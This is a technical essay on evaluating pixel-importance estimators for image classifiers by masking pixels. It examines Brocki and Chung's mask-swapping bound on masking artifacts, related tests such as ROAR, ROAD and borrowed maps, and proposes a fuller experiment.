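The assumption about equal information requires both random placement and masks arranged so that the two sets hide equal amounts of information. A network can often recover isolated blurred pixels from their neighbours, but a solid patch of the same total area can hide a whole head. If swapped MIF masks remove less information than swapped LIF masks, Δ̃ and the bound are both too small.

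The assumption that removing information never raises accuracy looks safer here. It could fail if the lowest-ranked pixels were evidence against the correct class, since masking them would then help the network and hide some of the damage from artifacts. Brocki and Chung saw such gains in later work, but only with estimators that keep the sign of the importance scores, whereas the estimators in this experiment use absolute values.

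### Where Szegedy's perturbations come in

The third line of the derivation depends on a contrast that Brocki and Chung draw with Szegedy and colleagues. If masking artifacts, unlike optimised perturbations, are not specific to the image, their average strength should stay the same after masks are swapped between images.

The 2013 perturbations fool the network every time on their own images, but most of them would probably do little on other images. If they were swapped between images as the method does with masks, they would cause hardly any damage. Δ̃ would be close to zero, and the bound would imply that the perturbations cause almost no artifacts, even though artifacts are their only effect. The method therefore works only for damage that persists when the mask or perturbation is applied to a different image.

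However, the bound compares averages over the whole validation set, so it does not require each artifact to survive the swap. A mask may lose the effect it had on the dog, as long as it disrupts the network's classification of the boat about as much in some other way. The derivation therefore does not need the full claim that artifacts are "not specific to the image".

### Two versions of the formula

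The main text of the paper gives a slightly different bound:

F_A ≤ U + Fˢ − Uˢ,

with all three areas taken from the estimator under test. It leaves out the step that ignores negative differences, and it does not mention the shift.

If the assumptions hold, the two bounds differ by how much more information the estimator's own LIF masks remove than squared SmoothGrad's do. The main-text version is therefore looser for a poor estimator. For a random ranking it is uninformative, because swapping a random mask gives another random mask, so Fˢ and Uˢ are practically equal. The bound is then U, which is the same as F for a random ranking.

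The drawback of the appendix version is that it compares masks from two different estimators. For example, it requires the swapped MIF masks of vanilla gradient to contain as much information as the swapped LIF masks of squared SmoothGrad, even though their pixels may be scattered quite differently. The published errors come from this version, since the main-text formula would give the random ranking an error about as large as its whole F, and the printed error is much smaller.

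### Results at two masking levels

Brocki and Chung report F and δ for masked shares of 0.2 and 0.4. The table adds the resulting interval for F_I. F, δ and the interval are in units of 10⁻².

| Estimator | F, n = 0.2 | δ | F_I | F, n = 0.4 | δ | F_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 3.8 | 0.4 | 3.4–3.8 | 12.6 | 1.7 | 10.9–12.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.5–4.8 | 14.8 | 1.6 | 13.2–14.8 |
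| SmoothGrad | 6.0 | 0.2 | 5.8–6.0 | 17.3 | 1.0 | 16.3–17.3 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 5.7 | 0.2 | 5.5–5.7 | 16.8 | 1.0 | 15.8–16.8 |
| Random | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3–2.1 | 8.1 | 3.0 | 5.1–8.1 |

SmoothGrad's masks reduced the network's accuracy by 43 percentage points, averaged over all masked shares up to 0.4, compared with 20 points for random masks. Under the bound, artifacts account for at most 2.5 of the 43 points.

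A ranking of two estimators still holds if their intervals do not overlap. At n = 0.4, every estimator beats the random ranking, integrated gradients beats vanilla gradient, and both versions of SmoothGrad beat integrated gradients. The intervals of the two SmoothGrad versions overlap between 16.3 and 16.8, so the test cannot rank them against each other.

At n = 0.2 all five intervals are separate, and SmoothGrad comes first. Its lead over squared SmoothGrad depends on the gap between 5.7 and 5.8, the smallest difference the printed figures can show, so rounding alone could close it. The intervals also don't account for sampling error, since δ covers only the artifacts.

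Masking more pixels doesn't make the test more precise. Between n = 0.2 and n = 0.4, SmoothGrad's F about tripled, while its δ grew about fivefold. The network's accuracy under SmoothGrad's MIF masks averaged only about 18% in that range, so a better ranking could lower it only a little further. Brocki and Chung stopped at 0.4 because U rises considerably beyond that point.

### What the swapped masks did

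The paper reports δ but not the areas used to compute it. One can work out most of them from the random row if a shifted mask still covers the same share of the image. In that case, a swapped random mask does as much damage as any other random mask, so Fˢ is 8.1 at n = 0.4. An error of 3.0 means that U + 8.1 − Uˢ = 3.0, so Uˢ exceeds U by 5.1.

SmoothGrad and squared SmoothGrad have the same error, 1.0, at this masking level. That is what one would expect if Δ̃ was zero or negative for both, which would leave δ equal to U. If so, U is about 1.0 and Uˢ about 6.1. For vanilla gradient, Fˢ is then 6.8, and the bound is

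1.0 + (6.8 − 6.1) = 1.7.

For integrated gradients, Fˢ is 6.7 and Δ̃ is 0.6.

Little of the bound comes from the swap. Most of it is U, which Brocki and Chung measured with each image's own masks. When they blurred the pixels that squared SmoothGrad ranked lowest, accuracy fell by only about 2.5 points, averaged over all masked shares from 0 to 40%. The artifacts of those masks can't have lowered accuracy by more than that, unless masking also helped the network in some other way.

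Moving squared SmoothGrad's LIF masks to other images raised the damage from 1.0 to about 6.1. If the second assumption holds and the artifacts kept their average strength, they account for at most 1.0 of the 6.1, and lost information accounts for at least 5.1. This is plausible, because a mask from another image often covers part of the object. But the experiment doesn't show it, because the method uses only the difference between the two swapped areas and never splits either area into artifacts and lost information.

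### Other tests of the same estimators

In the longer version of the paper, Brocki and Chung checked their ranking with a test that uses no fill. Following Dabkowski and Gal, they drew a box around the top 20% of pixels, leaving out stray ones, cropped the image to the box, enlarged the crop and gave it to the network. The score is

ln(a) − ln(S),

where a is the share of the image inside the box and S the average probability of the class. Lower is better.

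| Estimator | Class probability (S) | Area (a) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.617 | 0.813 | 0.275 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.617 | 0.808 | 0.269 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.619 | 0.712 | 0.140 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.610 | 0.586 | −0.040 |
| Random | 0.611 | 0.957 | 0.449 |

In both tests, every estimator outperforms the random ranking, and SmoothGrad outperforms vanilla gradient. In the crop test, squared SmoothGrad also clearly outperforms SmoothGrad. Brocki and Chung suggest that the crop test evaluates coarse regions, while the masking test evaluates single pixels.

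The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the class probability hardly varies between the rows and nearly all of the difference in score comes from the size of the box. An estimator can do well just by putting its top pixels close together. The order also depends on the rule for choosing pixels. When Brocki and Chung instead kept pixels with at least 20% of the highest importance score, integrated gradients (0.126) moved ahead of SmoothGrad (0.146).

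Retraining gives different results again. Hooker and colleagues found that only squared SmoothGrad, of these four estimators, beat a random ranking. Brocki and Chung suggest this is because a retrained network may use different information from the original.

In a follow-up, *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2023) stopped swapping masks and tried to reduce the artifacts. During training, they blacked out random pixels and small random squares in about half the batches. Unlike Hooker and colleagues, they trained only one network, without using any importance estimator, and then both computed and tested the importance scores on it. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 74.7%, compared with 76.2% after ordinary training.

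They also changed the measure of fidelity to the area between the MIF and LIF curves, now plotting the logit of the predicted class instead of accuracy. In the notation above, this area corresponds to

F − U = (F_I − U_I) + (F_A − U_A).

If artifacts do equal harm in both orders, they cancel out without any swap. A random ranking scores zero. *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* (Brocki, Marchadour and colleagues, 2022) had used the same measure, computed from accuracy, for lung scans. The two versions of SmoothGrad scored highest, at 0.62 and 0.61. "Fidelity" in these two papers is therefore a different quantity from F in the swapping paper.

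On Food101, a dataset of food photographs, the new training raised the fidelity of vanilla gradient from 15.5 to 24.8, integrated gradients from 22.6 to 29.4 and SmoothGrad from 22.2 to 28.9, all using the absolute values of the scores. Squared SmoothGrad stayed at about 31, the best result among estimators that ignore the sign of the scores. With the sign kept, integrated gradients rose from 11.6 to 67.7, overtaking squared SmoothGrad. The rise fits the idea that black pixels had been lowering both curves and hiding some of the difference between them. But a network trained on masked pictures may also use pixels differently, so the gain doesn't measure the size of the artifacts.

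In the follow-up, Brocki and Chung call masking artifacts and adversarial examples closely related, putting the two closer together than the earlier paper did. They expect training on random masks to protect a network only against random masks, and suggest adding adversarial training to rule out artifacts with more confidence. This advice seems to assume that an importance estimator's masks could exploit a network as an optimised perturbation does.

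### If the swap loses half of the artifact

MIF masks seem more likely than LIF masks to lose some of their effect on another image, because they follow the gradient and often the outline of the object, while LIF masks mostly cover the background. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares one result of masking guided by integrated gradients to an adversarial example, because the masking removed most of the score but left the picture looking almost intact.

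Suppose that swapped MIF masks keep only half of their artifact damage and swapped LIF masks keep all of it. Then Δ̃ ≈ ½F_A − U_A, and solving for F_A gives

F_A ≤ 2(U + max(Δ̃, 0)) = 2δ.

The error doubles. If the masks lose half their artifact damage in both orders, Δ̃ is half of F_A − U_A, and the bound becomes U + 2·max(Δ̃, 0). This loss affects the bound less, because U comes from unswapped masks. The table shows both cases at n = 0.4, with U = 1.0.

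| Estimator | F_I as published | Both orders lose half | Only MIF loses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 10.9–12.6 | 10.2–12.6 | 9.2–12.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.2–14.8 | 12.6–14.8 | 11.6–14.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 16.3–17.3 | 16.3–17.3 | 15.3–17.3 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 15.8–16.8 | 15.8–16.8 | 14.8–16.8 |

All four estimators still beat the random ranking, which cannot exceed 8.1. But the intervals of vanilla gradient and integrated gradients touch at 12.6 when both orders lose half, and overlap when only MIF loses half. In the second case, squared SmoothGrad also stays only just above integrated gradients.

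More generally, if a fraction k of the MIF artifacts remains after the swap, the error is δ/k. We can then calculate how large k must be for each ranking to hold.

| Ranking | Share needed, n = 0.2 | Share needed, n = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient above random | 24% | 38% |
| Integrated gradients above vanilla gradient | 30% | 73% |
| SmoothGrad above integrated gradients | 17% | 40% |
| Squared SmoothGrad above integrated gradients | 22% | 50% |
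| SmoothGrad above squared SmoothGrad | 67% | not established |

The shares are approximate because the errors at n = 0.2 have only one significant digit. Still, the lighter masking is clearly the safer basis for most of the rankings. If nothing survives, the swapped masks give no information about F_A, and F is the only remaining limit on it.

Swapping masks could also add artifacts. LIF masks may do little harm on their own images because they blur smooth backgrounds, such as a clear sky, where blurring changes almost nothing. On another image, the same masks may blur fur or lettering and leave visible patches. Any such added damage makes Δ̃ too small, so the bound has to grow by the same amount. If the added damage were 2.0 of the 6.1 units, the error would rise from 1.7 to 3.7 for vanilla gradient and from 1.0 to 3.0 for both versions of SmoothGrad. Integrated gradients would then overlap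 with all three, though every estimator would still be ahead of the random ranking.

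## Evidence on whether artifacts survive the swap

The bound on masking artifacts holds only if the artifacts keep their average strength when a mask moves to another image. Brocki and Chung call this a "natural assumption" and do not test it separately. A swap preserves only some properties of a mask, so whether the assumption holds depends on which properties cause the artifacts.

### What the swap preserves

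A swapped mask covers the same share of the image as the original, uses the same kind of fill, and has pixels that are just as scattered or clumped. If these properties cause most of the damage, a swap should hardly change the amount of damage. A result from Jain and colleagues is consistent with this. On a ResNet, black squares placed by a random ranking did about as much damage as those placed by the network's own explanation.

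*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) tested the effect of scatter by replacing pixels in ImageNet photographs with zeros or random noise and tracking the score of the target class. At first, replacing pixels in random order lowered the score quickly compared with following the rankings from importance estimators, although a random order should lower it most slowly. Three estimators that pick isolated pixels, including the plain gradient, always beat three that pick adjoining ones, such as Grad-CAM.

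To separate the effect of scattering the masked pixels from the effect of their location, the study masked n pixels chosen at random from the N that Grad-CAM ranked highest. N was between 15,000 and 30,000, out of 50,176 pixels in the image. This did more damage than masking Grad-CAM's top n pixels or n random pixels from the whole image. The extra damage peaked when n was about half of N and disappeared as n approached N.

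The number of edges in the mask is a possible explanation. If a mask covers a random share p of a region, the chance that it covers exactly one of two neighbouring pixels is 2p(1−p), which is highest at p = ½. The damage was therefore greatest when the mask had the most edges, and a swap preserves the number of edges. But zeros and noise create sharper edges than blur does, so scatter may matter less in Brocki and Chung's experiment.

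### Masks that follow the gradient

Gradient-based estimators use the same gradient as an adversarial search, so part of a mask's effect may depend on how well the mask matches the gradient at one image. This part would vanish on an image with a different gradient.

The linear example with 784 pixels shows how strong such a match can be. With every pixel at 0.5, 406 pixels raise the score by 0.05 each and 378 lower it by the same amount. Blacking out 78 random pixels, a tenth of the image, lowers the score by 0.14 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.42. Blacking out 78 of the pixels that raise the score lowers it by 3.9, which is about nine standard deviations from the average for random masks.

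Suppose the mask moves to an equally bright image with a different gradient, where only a share q of the 78 pixels raise the score and the rest lower it. The mask then lowers the score by 3.9 × (2q − 1), so half of the effect remains when q is three quarters and none remains when q is one half.

This argument applies less strongly to Brocki and Chung's swapping experiment, because their estimators used absolute values. In the linear example, all 784 absolute values are equal, so the ranking is arbitrary and its masks do no more harm than random ones. In a deep network, ranking by absolute value selects pixels to which the score is sensitive but does not account for whether the fill will raise or lower the score, so many of the effects cancel.

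A mask's effect can still depend on whether it matches the image. If the mask covers the top 20% of pixels, which hold 80% of the squared gradient, and the fill pushes the score up or down at random, the score typically changes √(0.8/0.2) = 2 times as much as with a random mask of the same size. The mask would lose this advantage on an unrelated image.

Signed rankings carry the greater risk. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* compared an integrated-gradients result to an adversarial example, and that result came from a signed ranking. The test filled each gap by simple inpainting, which leaves few visible marks. Integrated gradients lowered the score fastest at first, but then its curve levelled off. Masking 10% of the pixels in a picture of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog removed most of the score.

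Two other estimators in the review did not produce such cases. Occlusion analysis covers patches of 32 by 32 pixels and records the effect, and layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score back through the network one layer at a time. Their importance maps are also less detailed. For VGG-16, the average map compressed to 698 bytes for occlusion and 1,828 for relevance propagation, versus 5,795 for integrated gradients. A mask based on a more detailed map can more easily single out sensitive pixels.

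Brocki and Chung's follow-up paper cites this review for the broader claim that certain estimators do well in masking tests because they strongly trigger artifacts, not because they describe the model faithfully. The dog example makes this plausible for signed integrated gradients, but it is hard to be sure even there, because the masked pixels did contribute to the score. By Brocki and Chung's own definition, masking those pixels removes information relevant to the model, even if a person would hardly notice the loss.

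### Masks that reveal the class

A mask computed for a photograph of a dog often has roughly the outline of a dog, so the mask alone can reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this using mutual information. I(A;B) is the average number of bits by which knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A. For a label C, a mask M and a masked image x′, they derive

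I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′).

The left side is all the information the masked image gives about its label, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information the image adds once the mask is known, and this is what a masking test should measure. The second is the information the mask gives by itself. The last is the information the mask would add once the masked image is known.

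In their example, the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. Suppose both sides are equally likely, so the label holds one bit, and the mask covers the whole object. With a grey fill, the position of the grey shows which side the object was on. The three terms are 0, 1 and 0, and a retrained network can be right every time although the object is gone. If the fill looks exactly like the background, the terms are 0, 1 and 1, so the total is 0 and the network can only guess.

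To measure the effect, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, while a network trained on the full images reached 85%. Another small network identified pixels with a flat fill almost without error. The last term in the identity is therefore close to zero for such fills, and nearly all of the mask's information enters the result.

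Their remedy is a fill that is hard to recognise, which they call noisy linear imputation. It estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

x = ⅙ × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + ¹⁄₁₂ × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours).

If neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves their equations together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot learn to detect the exact averages.

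Rong and colleagues ranked eight importance estimators under different test conditions and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Flat fill | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| MIF and LIF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MIF and LIF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MIF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
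| With and without retraining, LIF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining hardly changed the rankings under the new fill, so they leave it out and call the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". ROAD took 33 seconds per estimator, compared with 3,903 seconds for retraining with a flat fill.

A swap removes almost all the class information from a mask, because a mask from a randomly chosen photograph has almost no relation to the new image's label. Any effect that depends on this information therefore cannot survive the swap. It is less clear how much this matters for Brocki and Chung's bound, because their network never trained on masked pictures and so could not have learned which masks go with which labels.

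An ordinary network might still respond to an outline. A dog-shaped blur could support the label "dog" on its own image but hurt classification of a picture of a boat, so the damage would grow after the swap. For MIF masks, this would make the bound on artifacts larger than necessary, which is safe. For LIF masks, where the visible part has the outline, it would make the bound too small.

### Scattered and solid masks under blur

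The method also assumes that swapped MIF and LIF masks remove equal amounts of information, which is doubtful if one kind of mask is more scattered than the other. Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between directly neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10. One visible neighbour therefore predicts about 79% of the variance of a missing pixel, so blurring an isolated pixel removes little information.

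A solid mask hides much more. A single block covering 20% of a 224 by 224 photograph is about 100 pixels wide, so its centre is 50 pixels from anything visible, and the network has only the blurred copy to work from. If the radius of 14 pixels is the standard deviation of the Gaussian filter, a pattern that repeats every 100 pixels keeps 68% of its contrast, one that repeats every 50 pixels keeps 21%, and one that repeats every 20 pixels keeps less than 0.01%. The shape of a large animal may survive this blur, but fur and lettering do not. Scattered dots over the same animal would leave most of its fur visible.

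Scatter can thus reduce the loss of information while increasing artifacts. The swap measures only the sum of the two effects. If swapped MIF masks cause 2.0 units more artifact damage than swapped LIF masks but remove 2.0 units less information, the total damage is equal and the swap shows no difference. This cancellation is most worrying for vanilla gradient, because the bound compares its isolated MIF pixels with squared SmoothGrad's LIF masks, which probably form larger patches.

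### When masks are familiar to the network

The remove-and-retrain method (ROAR) of Hooker and colleagues reduces artifacts by making masks a normal part of the training data. But Brocki and Chung object that the retrained network may use different information from the original.

Masks that leak the class cause a second problem. In MIF order, a good estimator should make the retrained network inaccurate, but a leaking mask keeps accuracy high. A random mask leaks nothing, so this bias favours the random ranking. This may partly explain why only squared SmoothGrad beat a random ranking in the tests by Hooker and colleagues, but it is unlikely to be the full explanation, since squared SmoothGrad's masks presumably leak too.

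Training can change how a network responds to masked pictures while leaving its behaviour on complete ones much the same. In one experiment, networks learned to recognise shapes in artificial scenes where floor colour had little effect on the final prediction. One kind of extra training encouraged them to react to floor colour while the picture was still partly hidden, and another encouraged them to ignore it. The networks then differed in their sensitivity to partly hidden pictures. Good accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence about how the original network handled masks.

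Researchers still use retraining, often alongside tests that avoid it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, 2026) tested a new version of integrated gradients with ROAR on CIFAR-10 and ROAD on ImageNet, and their method ranked first in both. They also subtract the score for deleting pixels from the score for inserting them, reasoning that the effects of unnatural images cancel. The effects cancel only if they are equally strong for insertion and deletion.

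Brocki and Chung's alternative, feature perturbation augmentation, gives some of the best evidence that images share artifacts, because its random black masks don't depend on any image or estimator. In the settings for ImageNet and Food101, each pixel of a selected batch turns black with a probability between 0 and 0.3. Each blackened pixel also has a 1% chance of becoming the corner of a black square up to 10 pixels wide. With these settings, the masks hide about 20% of an image at the average probability and about 38% at the highest.

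This training changed the effect of masks that estimators had computed for particular images. With signed scores, masking in LIF order first covers pixels that count against the predicted class, so the logit should rise at first. It fell immediately in the ordinary network, but after the training it first rose and then fell on all three datasets. Training on unrelated masks evidently removed much of the damage, so the damage probably did not depend on an exact match between mask and image.

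A comparison with random erasing, an older technique that covers one random rectangle per training image, supports this. Networks trained that way behaved much like ordinary ones, and their logits again fell immediately. Training on single rectangles did not prepare them for scattered pixels. This suggests that the arrangement of the mask matters, and a swap preserves that arrangement.

The gain in fidelity is harder to interpret. Scores for signed integrated gradients rose from 15.9 to 61.8 on ImageNet and from 14.0 to 59.6 on CIFAR-10, in addition to the jump on Food101. A wide gap between the MIF and LIF curves would result from a faithful signed ranking, but also from one that exploits the gradient by covering whichever pixels push the logit furthest in the desired direction. Training on random masks probably does not prevent such exploits, as Brocki and Chung acknowledge, so the new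 scores may still reflect them.

### A partial test with borrowed maps

The closest thing to a direct test is Grabska-Barwińska's *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020). She used an image's importance map to mask pixels until the network changed its label, then recorded how much signal the image had lost, measured by the fall in its L2 norm. She repeated this with maps that the same method had produced for other images. Those maps have the same statistics as the image's own map, such as how coarse the patterns are.

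With VGG-16 and maps averaged over all its layers, masking pixels from most to least important by the image's own map changed the label after about 4% of the signal was removed. With a borrowed map, the label changed after 8 percentage points more was removed. For an evenly bright picture with a black fill, this is an increase from about 8% to 23% of the pixels. When the least important pixels were masked first (LIF), using the image's own map instead of a borrowed one let 15 percentage points more signal be removed before the label changed.

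Borrowed MIF masks are clearly less harmful than the image's own, as expected if the image's own map finds important pixels. But the difference reflects both lost information and any artifacts that failed to transfer, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Grabska-Barwińska points out that borrowed maps should do equal damage in MIF and LIF order if the artifacts are the same in both. They did not in either VGG-16 or ResNet-50, and the gap depended on the layer that supplied the map. This supports Brocki and Chung's decision to measure the gap instead of assuming it is zero, and it casts doubt on methods that subtract the result for one order from the result for the other. However, Grabska-Barwińska does not report shifting the maps, so objects in the centre of both pictures may account for some of the gap.

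The other result concerns ResNet-50, which shrinks its layers in a way that leaves fine patterns in some importance maps. Borrowed maps from those layers changed the label sooner, by a similar amount in both orders. These artifacts evidently affect the label even on images they didn't come from. The experiment doesn't show whether their effect is equally strong on their own images, as the bound requires.

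### A fuller test

A limited search of the literature found no test that goes further than this. One could be built by comparing four kinds of mask, all covering the same share of the picture:

- the image's own mask;
- a mask from another image of the same class;
- a mask from an image of a different class;
- a random pattern with the same clumping but no recognisable outline.

The four masks hide different things, so the test has to separate the effect of artifacts from the effect of lost information. One way is to run each masked image twice, once with the blurred fill and once without any fill. To run without fill, a vision transformer can drop the masked patches, and layer masking does something similar for a convolutional network. Both versions hide the same area, so the drop in accuracy from no fill to blurred fill estimates the artifact's effect. The estimate will be somewhat low,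 because the blurred fill still contains some information.

Each explanation of the damage predicts a different result for MIF masks:

| Main cause of the artifact | Own mask | Same class | Other class | Random pattern | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill, masked share and arrangement | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal | All four stay equal |
| Match with the image's gradient | Largest | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller | Own mask loses much of its lead |
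| Outline resembles an object | Small | Small | Largest | In between | Order probably unchanged |

The result would replace the assumption in the bound with a measured value. If blur lowered accuracy by 10 points with an image's own MIF mask and by 7 points with masks from other classes, 70% of the artifact would have survived. At a masked share of 0.4, and assuming LIF artifacts survive fully, ranking SmoothGrad above integrated gradients requires 40% survival, and ranking integrated gradients above vanilla gradient requires 73%. A survival rate of 70% would therefore support only the first ranking.

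Adversarially trained networks complicate the comparison because their gradients, and therefore their masks, differ from those of standard networks. *EvalAttAI* (2023) reports no consensus on whether adversarially trained networks have more faithful importance maps. The test should apply each network's masks to both networks, so that a change in the masks does not look like a change in vulnerability.

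The test also needs a control that is known to depend on the image. *EvalAttAI* describes an earlier method, c-Eval, that runs an adversarial attack on only the most important pixels. Such a perturbation should fool the network on the image it was made for and lose most of its effect on others, while a universal perturbation should keep much of its effect. If the test gives the same result for both perturbations, equal results for the four masks would mean little.

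The ImageNet validation set is large enough to make the 3-point loss in the example easy to detect. With 50,000 images, the standard error of each accuracy is at most 0.22 percentage points. Comparing the artifacts of two kinds of mask involves four accuracies, so the standard error of the comparison is at most about 0.45 points if their errors are independent.
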